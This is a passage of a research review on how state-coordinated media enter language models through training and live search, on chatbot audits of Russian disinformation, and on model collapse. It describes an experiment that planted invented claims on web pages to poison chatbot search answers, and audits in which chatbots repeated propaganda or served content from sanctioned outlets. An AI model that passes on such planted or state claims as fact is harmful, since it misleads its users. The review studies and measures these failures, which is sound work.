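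The team then used language models as judges to cover more questions and models. On questions about China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern.

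These percentages measure how often one answer looks more favorable, not by how much. A model that added one polite clause to every Chinese answer could score 100%. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favorable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of prompts, which shows that DeepSeek's slant is more consistent, but not how much stronger it is.

Researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favorable answers in Chinese. WildChat contains only conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access, and the team added the other two sites after a referee questioned how representative it was.

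The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. They read 98 of these conversations. In 29, users wanted a question answered, and in 46 they asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. The texts ChatGPT wrote could end up online and enter a later crawl, although the team did not track what users did with them.

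### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media is responsible, the same gap should appear in other countries with controlled media. The sixth study covers 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language. This makes it more likely that one country's media dominate the text in that language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in the national language and in English. They then used GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus to compare the answers. They measured media control with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

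The less free a country's press, the more favorable the models' answers about its government tended to be in the national language compared with English. For countries with the freest media, the answers were about equally favorable in both languages or slightly less favorable in the national one.

Several checks support a link to the country's own media. The pattern mostly disappeared when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more complimentary in certain languages. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language made little difference, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Five other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results.

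The gaps were much smaller for questions about leaders, which fits this view less well because state media cover leaders heavily. The researchers attribute the smaller gaps to the tendency of the models, especially Claude, to avoid judging individual politicians.

The relationship is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text on the web in their languages. A model trained on little Turkmen text may answer differently from one trained on a lot of Danish text, even if the media in Turkmenistan and Denmark were equally free. The team excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

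### The results with newer models

The published studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorization test and both language comparisons with models that were current when the article appeared, and reported the results on a companion website.

The newer models completed the state phrases much more often than the older ones, and still at least as often as general web phrases. All of them gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the models' extra favorability in the national language tended to be greater where the press was less free (correlation −0.89). DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China of nine models in both languages, and some of its English answers used party expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy".

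The replication suggests that two years of development had not removed the gap, which answers the complaint that the original findings were out of date. It uses the same methods as the original studies, so it can't identify the cause any better than they could. Higher memorization is also ambiguous, because larger models generally memorize more of all their training data.

### Other explanations for the language gap

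The 37-country study is the researchers' best evidence against another possible explanation, that people write more warmly about their country in their own language whether or not the government controls the press. If that were enough to explain the difference, Danish and Norwegian answers should also be warmer than English ones, and they generally aren't. The Llama experiment also found a larger shift from scripted news than from other Chinese text.

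But the CulturaX sample also made Llama's answers more favorable to the Chinese government, even though the team had removed the documents that overlapped with state-coordinated media. The shift may reflect the ordinary tone of Chinese writing, or it may be an indirect effect of state control, since people who write under censorship avoid criticism. The experiment can't separate the two. If the second explanation is right, filtering out state articles would leave much of the influence in place, because the criticism that people couldn't publish would still be missing from the data.

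Another possible explanation is that companies put more effort into training assistants in English, which might make a model more careful or more critical in English for reasons unrelated to state media. When a referee called the gap between languages unsurprising, the researchers replied that models share much of their internal structure across languages and that assistant training in one language can carry over to others. American companies presumably don't train their models to favor authoritarian governments, so this training could have erased the gap, yet it persists.

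That is a good answer to the claim that the result was obvious. It doesn't rule out uneven assistant training as a partial cause. In the Llama experiment, the effect was weaker after Chinese instructions, which suggests that the language of this training matters. Testing the same commercial models before and after assistant training would help, but the companies would have to provide access to the earlier versions.

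Using language models as judges is less of a concern for the findings on China, because the nine human assistants found the same gap and correcting the model judges' ratings against a sample of human labels barely changed the results. There is less evidence that the judge was reliable in the 37-country study. Results were similar when GPT-4o judged Claude's answers instead of Claude 3 Opus, but this compares one model judge with another. For the Claude models, the pattern was also somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the national language than in English.

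The most serious gap is that nobody outside the companies can compare GPT-4o with an otherwise identical model that was not trained on the products of state media control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that state media control best explains the six results together, even though each has other possible explanations.

Their argument combines three pieces of evidence, each from a different source. They found the state text in CulturaX, showed its effect in Llama, and measured the language gap in GPT and Claude. The findings make a strong case that state-coordinated text gets through crawling and filtering and can change a model's answers. They also make it likely that such text contributes to the gap in commercial models, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains.

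### Where the influence should be strongest

The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of content, words its key ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in its own country. Chinese state media meet these conditions fairly well. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, and Chinese is scarce compared with English in most training corpora. By contrast, a Russian campaign in English has to compete with far more text from other sources.

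The conditions also apply to institutions other than the press. The team collected childhood vaccine schedules from 59 countries and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, when a child should receive each dose. Health ministries publish these schedules in consistent wording and are the only official source for them. When a dose's timing differed from the American schedule, the models were more likely to give the country's own timing if most speakers of the language lived there. They still gave the American timing for these doses in 50.8% to 68.8% of cases.

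## The view that live search, not training, carries state claims into answers

Waight and colleagues studied what models absorb in training. Many people who audit chatbots favor a simpler explanation for the Russian claims they find in answers. They think the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question, finds little except a state-aligned page, and summarizes it. If they are right, a false claim can reach users without being copied millions of times or entering any training corpus.

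The explanation relies on the idea of a *data void*, a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so that whoever writes about it dominates the search results. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in ordinary search engines, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) retells one of their cases. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups went online before any official account, and people who searched for the town's name found them. A list of search results full of blogs and fringe forums can put users on their guard, but a chatbot turns the same pages into a confident paragraph.

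Data voids would also explain why chatbots do well on some subjects and badly on others. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which news outlets had covered heavily in many languages, all except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity, according to Lawfare. Chatbots have more trouble with claims so obscure that no mainstream outlet has checked them.

### One page can be enough

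Guerra and colleagues tested the idea with claims they had invented, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They checked that the claims were not already online, had ChatGPT write one web page for each of 56 claims, and published the pages. Then they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search, short questions containing the key terms.

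Material from the planted pages appeared in 31% of the tests, nearly always with a link. Only 26.8% of the planted content that the models used or cited came with a warning. Asking in a skeptical tone made little difference. The claims did not exist before the experiment, so no model could have learned them in training. This makes the experiment very good evidence that search alone can put a false claim into an answer.

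Whether search engines had indexed the page mattered much more. The researchers put 20 pages on an established domain and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. The other 15 were on new sites that they left for search engines to discover. The success rate for the first two groups was 42.3%. If every claim got the same number of questions, none of the successes came from the 15 unsubmitted pages.

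A page may also need different qualities to do well in search than to pass a training filter. In a separate analysis of ordinary web pages, accurate technical terms and statistics were each associated with about twice the odds that ChatGPT would retrieve a page, while fluent prose was associated with lower odds. These are correlations from one chatbot. If they hold more widely, a military bulletin full of dates and figures has an advantage in search even if it is clumsily translated.

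The experiment's 31% is the chance that a planted page reaches a user whom somebody has already prompted to ask about the invented term, and most people will never ask about it.

### The audit that set data voids against grooming

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, applied the idea to the Pravda network. On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions in English, from Manchester and Bern. With four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, they collected 416 answers.

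Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three others concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" The other five closely followed details in Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Every question asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of linked sources.

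Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four used the link to support the claim. Of the other 30, ten said reports conflicted, ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

All 34 Pravda links came from five narrow questions, two of them NewsGuard's, and none came from the three broad questions. Copilot supplied 28 of the links. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because they find no better sources, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

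This account explains the links convincingly, but the false answers less well. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, going by its error rate of 13.5% in each city, and it never linked to a Pravda site. At least 17 of the 21 did not use a Pravda link as support. They could have come from other websites or from training, or the chatbots could have made them up. The researchers think the answers are unlikely to have been made up, partly because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions. But models that had learned the same false claim in training would also give the same answer.

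Alyukov and colleagues also reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. But a link is a sign of search, so the absence of links is weak evidence about training. A groomer relying on search would also do best on obscure topics, where fewer sources compete. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the same subject. Copying this indiscriminately will still fill many voids, even if the network doesn't target them.

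NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, accepts much of this. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, he argues that misinformation sites are often the only news AI models can get. The two sides therefore agree more about how the claims reach the answers than about whether anyone planned it.

### Why NewsGuard found 33% and Alyukov found 5%

The two audits covered overlapping subjects and took place within about two months of each other, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in their questioning and scoring methods.

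NewsGuard asked chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, which gives the chatbot a reason to check. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were leading or malign, but none of the 13 questions Alyukov and colleagues used was. Three of those 13 were about well-known claims, and any chatbot with a search tool should answer them correctly.

NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They complain that NewsGuard did not publish all of its prompts or its coding scheme, which makes it hard to rescore the answers.

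Publicity about NewsGuard's audit may also have helped by filling some of the voids the audit had found. When the second team asked its questions, the audit had been online for almost seven weeks and newspapers had covered it.

### The audits of 2026

The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on much stranger claims, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Its researchers took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. One was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. The researchers asked models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral about the narratives in English, German and French.

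In 16.6% of the answers, the models endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without telling the user that the material came from a sanctioned organization. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the foundation favorably at least once. OpenAI objected that its model in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and had since been retired. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as a measure of ChatGPT, but it doesn't change how the claims got into the answers.

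Reporters Without Borders ran a different kind of test in June and August 2026. It asked six chatbots outright for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied it, with links and verbatim excerpts, according to The Insider. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so only after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that the chatbots sometimes supplied the content after reading pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. Someone who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from, so the test is better evidence about the enforcement of sanctions than about deception. Meta AI's refusal does show that a company can keep its chatbot from supplying this content.

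The highest rate comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses disinformation risk. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models with questions about known data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, with 128 answers from each model.

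The 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim while casting doubt on it. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude reported the Russian Defense Ministry's announcement but added that every report it could find came from Russian state media. Mistral, in one of its answers, simply said yes. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

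A test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), had more reassuring results. They took 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the questions to six popular chatbots in mid-July. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

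### How the questions and the scoring set the rate

| Audit | Questions | Answers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| NewsGuard | Neutral, leading and manipulative prompts on 15 Pravda claims | Repeat the claim as fact or with only a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions, some on well-known claims | Confirm the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned website | Endorse the claim or treat it as legitimate | 17% |
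| NPR | Neutral and leading questions on 15 recent claims | Fail to debunk the claim fully | About 25% |
| GDI | Topics that lack mainstream coverage | Repeat the claim, with or without a caveat | 70–71% |
| GDI, same answers | Topics that lack mainstream coverage | Present the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

The last two rows come from the same answers, so the scoring method alone can cut a rate by more than half. Demos's figure is 17%, but it would be 47% if it also counted the answers that left out the source's background.

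The wording of a question also affects how often chatbots cite state sources. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages, and found that almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, according to the Ukrainian news site dev.ua. A loaded question probably contains terms that state outlets use, which would lead the search tool to their pages.

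The language of the question also affects the answer. Euronews (2026) reports that when the research group Policy Genome questioned DeepSeek in Russian, its answers endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29% of instances, while its answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate. Answers also vary by chance. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got answers ranging from a statement that there was no evidence for the claim to a flat assertion that it was true. Auditors who ask each question only once could record either answer.

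These rates come from questions that researchers chose because they expected trouble. Google complained to NPR that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Alyukov and colleagues defend chatbots on similar grounds, arguing that a false answer appears only when a user asks something very specific about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Only the companies know how often people ask such questions, so the rates don't show how many false answers people read.

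A chatbot's error rate also means little without knowing what users would otherwise have found. NPR therefore ran the same questions through search engines and counted the cases where every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left the claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did so more often. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Search can bring in corrections as quickly as falsehoods if someone has written them. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) similarly found that web search moderately improved models' performance on claims checked by the American site PolitiFact.

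### What state media articles do to an answer

The audits can't control which pages a chatbot finds. Li and colleagues controlled the text given to models in an experiment on territorial disputes, using the state media articles they had extracted from FineWeb. They asked models to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions written in English and in the claimants' languages. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B with no retrieved text, with Wikipedia articles and with state media articles.

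The state media articles were either *foreign-targeted*, written in English, or *domestic-targeted*, written mostly in a country's own language. For each type, the researchers either retrieved articles only from the country whose language the question was in, or pooled articles from all the claimants. Articles from different claimants can differ widely. In English, for example, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

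The team measured three things:

- how often a model's English answer agreed with Wikipedia;
- how consistent its answers were across languages;
- how much more often it agreed with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the other claimants' languages.

The last of these is a relative difference, so 100% means twice as often. It exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R when they answered from one country's foreign-targeted articles. The answers differed less when the models used the same countries' domestic articles. Li and colleagues leave open whether this is because governments write more polemically for foreigners or because models accept English text more readily.

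Pooling the claimants' articles made every model more consistent across languages and reduced the gap, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Overall, adding state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings, left it about the same in 6 and raised it in 2. Adding Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8 settings. This comparison favors Wikipedia, because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia. That bias does not affect comparisons between the kinds of state media.

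The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so the retrieved text must have caused the changes. However, the setting was artificial because the models had only state media to draw on, while an ordinary search would usually add other sources. The closest real situations are a data void or a language in which one government publishes most of the news. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at discounting a partisan source.

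### Telling search from training

When a chatbot repeats a state claim, researchers have three ways to work out whether it came from a live web search or the model's training.

The most direct test of this view is to question models with search switched off. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested four open models this way: Google's Gemma 3 and three adaptations of it by other developers, two for Ukrainian and one for Russian. They asked in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested wartime narratives, including denial of the Bucha massacre. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most firmly. Search cannot explain these differences, so training affects how models handle state claims, though not in the direction the models' labels suggest.

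A model that gives a false answer with search off may not have learned the claim in training, because it may have just agreed with a loaded question. Researchers could check this by including invented claims like those of Guerra and colleagues. If the model accepts the invented claims as often as the Kremlin's with search off, it is probably just agreeing with the questions.

DFRLab and Waight and colleagues used another method, the completion test. It can detect whether a text was in the training data, but it doesn't show what the model would assert.

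Researchers can also ask about claims newer than the model's training data. Guerra and colleagues designed their whole experiment around such claims. Some of NPR's questions almost certainly qualify, since a chatbot in mid-July 2026 is unlikely to have trained on reports of a shelling in June. GDI's question about Volnoye probably does too, because the Russian announcement came in July.

The main audits did much less to separate search from training. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search and never switched search off. The rates from Demos, NPR and GDI are for models that could search. Citations help only in part, because a link shows that a chatbot searched, but chatbots can also search without citing anything. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did this, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the wording of its answers.

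Even when search supplies a claim, training affects what the model does with it. Claude traced all the reports on Volnoye to Russian state media, while Mistral sometimes repeated the ministry's claim as fact. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR quotes, supports a role for both search and training. Wack's working paper found that AI tools err more often when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better once fact-checking articles enter their training data.

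The case that live search carries state claims into answers is therefore strongest for new and obscure claims, which a model often could not have picked up in training. It is weaker for old narratives, such as the one about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, because they have had years to enter training corpora and no audit has compared the same chatbots' answers about them with search on and off.

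### From search results back to the web

If search is the main route, developers should be able to keep most state claims out of answers by blocking the sites that publish them. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Other websites may have repeated the claims, which would have let Claude find them without visiting any site on the list.

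The main reply to the claim that training doesn't matter is that chatbot users can add to those copies by posting the answers they get. A posted answer, like the travel writer's page about the dam in Karvenia, can carry a claim into later training data even if the first model found it only through search. Blocking the original sites later would not remove the post.

Each such post matters more in a data void, where it might be one of a handful of pages on the subject rather than one of thousands. The next chatbot to search for Volnoye could treat it as independent confirmation. None of these audits tracked what users did with the answers, so they can't show how often this happens.

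## The dispute over whether models decay when trained on model output

Some researchers expect training on model output to damage later models, whatever the text is about. Each generation would learn from a slightly poorer copy of human writing and pass on a poorer one still. Critics reply that serious decay happens only if developers throw away the human text they already have. Both sides expect rare content to suffer most, and that would include a version of events that few people have published.

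### The original result

The usual name for this decay, *model collapse*, comes from a 2023 preprint. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published the final version in Nature. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of its data, meaning the improbable cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The researchers attribute this to three kinds of error that build up over generations:

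- *Statistical error.* Each model learns from a finite sample, which may happen to contain no example of something unlikely. This is the main cause.
- *Expressivity error.* A model may be unable to represent the true shape of the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- *Approximation error.* The training procedure may miss the best available model even with unlimited data.

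Statistical error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a model mentions a certain strike in one of every million sentences it writes, and a developer trains the next model only on half a million of those sentences. There is a 61% chance that none of them mentions the strike. A model that copied its training frequencies exactly would then give the strike a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover it.

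The team tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset of the same size for training the next generation, and they repeated the process for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The model trained on real articles scored 34, and training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, perplexity rose only slightly.

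One example in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* starts from a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued writing about architecture, but the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The experiment fine-tuned a very small model instead of pretraining one from scratch. It also generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so removes unusual phrasing. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how fast unusual phrasing would disappear through training on ordinary chatbot output.

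### The loss of variety in one variable

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single number instead of text. Start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². Draw n numbers from it and fit a new bell curve to them, using their average as the new mean and their average squared distance from that mean as the new variance. The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is too small on average:

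expected new variance = ((n − 1) / n) × σ²

Now draw n numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and fit again. After k rounds, the expected variance is ((n − 1) / n)ᵏ × σ². The share of the original variance that remains, on average, is:

| Numbers drawn per round | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
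| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Extreme values become rare much faster than the variance shrinks. In the original distribution, about 1 number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, numbers that far from the mean occur about once in 1.4 million draws.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the actual variance still shrinks to zero, because gains and losses multiply. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 25% less than at the start. With ten numbers per round, the variance in a typical chain falls by about 11% a round, while a few chains with very large variances keep the average from falling.

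Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the number of rounds before the variance becomes negligible grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n, which is enormous for a web corpus. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the variance doesn't collapse at all if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the number of rounds.

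### Replacing old data or adding to it

All these calculations assume that each generation learns only from the output of the one before. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a symbol in the Nature paper that had obscured this assumption. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that new text on the web adds to old text instead of replacing it.

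They pretrained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round they generated a new dataset as large as the original. In one condition it replaced the previous data, and in the other they added it to everything collected so far. With replacement, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. With accumulation, they stayed as good or improved. The extra data doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets made only of the latest output still got worse, though more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

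The team also proved a result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from d input variables. Each round adds T examples with noise of variance σ². The error after n rounds is:

- with replacement: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n
- with accumulation: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation. The batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The result holds even though no new real data are added and the original data's share of the total falls to 1% by round 100.

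But models can lose some features of the data even when their average error is limited. In another experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the models seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

### More data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied a less dramatic kind of damage. Models normally improve at a predictable rate as their training data grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Language has a long tail: the i-th most common item occurs with a probability roughly proportional to 1/iᵝ, where β is greater than 1. Suppose a generator never produces anything rarer than the k-th item. In a simplified model of learning, the error of a second model trained on T of its outputs follows:

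error ≈ T^−(β−1)/β + k^−(β−1)

The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second doesn't. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the error levels off near 1% after about a million examples. More synthetic text of the same kind doesn't help, because the missing items aren't in it. The second term also grows in proportion to the number of generations.

A finite training set already cuts off some of the tail, and the settings companies use to generate text cut off more. Many systems discard the least likely next tokens. They may also lower the *temperature*, which makes likely tokens even likelier. Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Llama 2 7B, and a small model trained on synthetic examples to compute greatest common divisors failed to learn some of the rarer answers.

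Adding real text ends the plateau, but slowly. If a share π of the training data is real, the plateau lasts for roughly kᵝ/π examples. With 1% real data, the plateau in the example above would last until about 100 million examples. This calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, and the recovery is weaker when answers are uncertain.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Four concern what the models produce: variety falls toward zero, distinct groups in the data vanish or merge, rare content disappears, or the models invent content unlike the original data. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

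Researchers can disagree about the same graph because they define collapse differently. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The study called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the original results. In the Gaussian proof, the fitted curve moves farther from the true one because its mean drifts, not because its tails vanish. In the 2023 version of the OPT experiment, the error rose, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They argue that this isn't collapse under several of the definitions, though later models did produce strange text that the first would never have produced.

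Their main objection is that the alarming studies assume conditions unlike those at leading AI companies, which keep their old data rather than replacing it, collect more, and improve their filters. Even in the simplest replacement model, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that with a corpus the size of the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

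This is a strong argument against predictions that future models will be useless. It isn't an argument that nothing will be lost, and the researchers don't present it as one. They expect real rare content to disappear and say only that "how many and how quickly is unclear". (Two of the four, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so this isn't an outside assessment of it.)

Developers' practice falls between replacement and accumulation. Text accumulates on the web, but developers train on only a selection of it. The Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, kept fewer than 4% of the web documents it started with. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilize when models train on a sample of accumulated data, but that nobody has proved it.

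### Work from 2026

The alarmed view still appears in recent work. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as generally irreversible, and as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. They add that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for the Gaussian case. In their setup, old data accumulate, and each round adds an unlabelled mixture of real and generated numbers. They prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one as long as real data make up a fixed share of each new batch, however small. Even with no new real data, the expected loss of variance never exceeds twice the loss in the first round. With 100 original numbers, that limit is 2%, compared with a 63% loss after 100 rounds in which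 new data replace the old.

The guarantee covers the long run, over unlimited rounds of training with all old data retained. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, progress slows, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that developers need more human data than earlier work implied and that small, fixed proportions are not enough. The two papers need not contradict each other, because a long-run guarantee is little help in estimating how much human text a developer needs for the next few models.

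In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which features of language disappear first. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B over ten generations, each time starting from the original model and using 50,000 passages generated by the previous generation. Rare forms vanished before common ones. The link between sentence structure and meaning became more systematic for three generations, so a developer who stopped checking then could have concluded that the language was improving. It rose to 0.47 on their scale over those generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

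The team compared keeping a random 70% of the passages with keeping the 70% that another model rated best for coherence and for how well a reader could recover their content. Only the second method sustained the link between structure and meaning. This is encouraging for developers who filter carefully, but a passage can be coherent and easy to summarize while giving only the government's version of events.

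### Synthetic text made on purpose

Developers now deliberately generate large amounts of pretraining text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that synthetic text is inherently harmful. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, math problems and question-and-answer lists. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the rewritten text and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

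Models trained on the best ordinary web corpus scored 13.8. Tutorials alone scored 12.3, but an equal mix of tutorials and good web text scored 14.3. Math problems scored 15.2 alone and 15.3 when mixed with the web text. Performance peaked when 60% to 80% of the tokens were synthetic. The team used these findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. The best model trained on part of FinePhrase and web text scored 17.2.

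SmolLM2's output was better training data than Qwen 3's, even though Qwen 3 followed the required format every time when asked for math problems and SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68% of cases. Variety mattered more than neatness. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 texts began with the same word, a repetitiveness that the researchers call *template collapse*. Relying on only a few synthetic sources also makes a model more fragile, according to research cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

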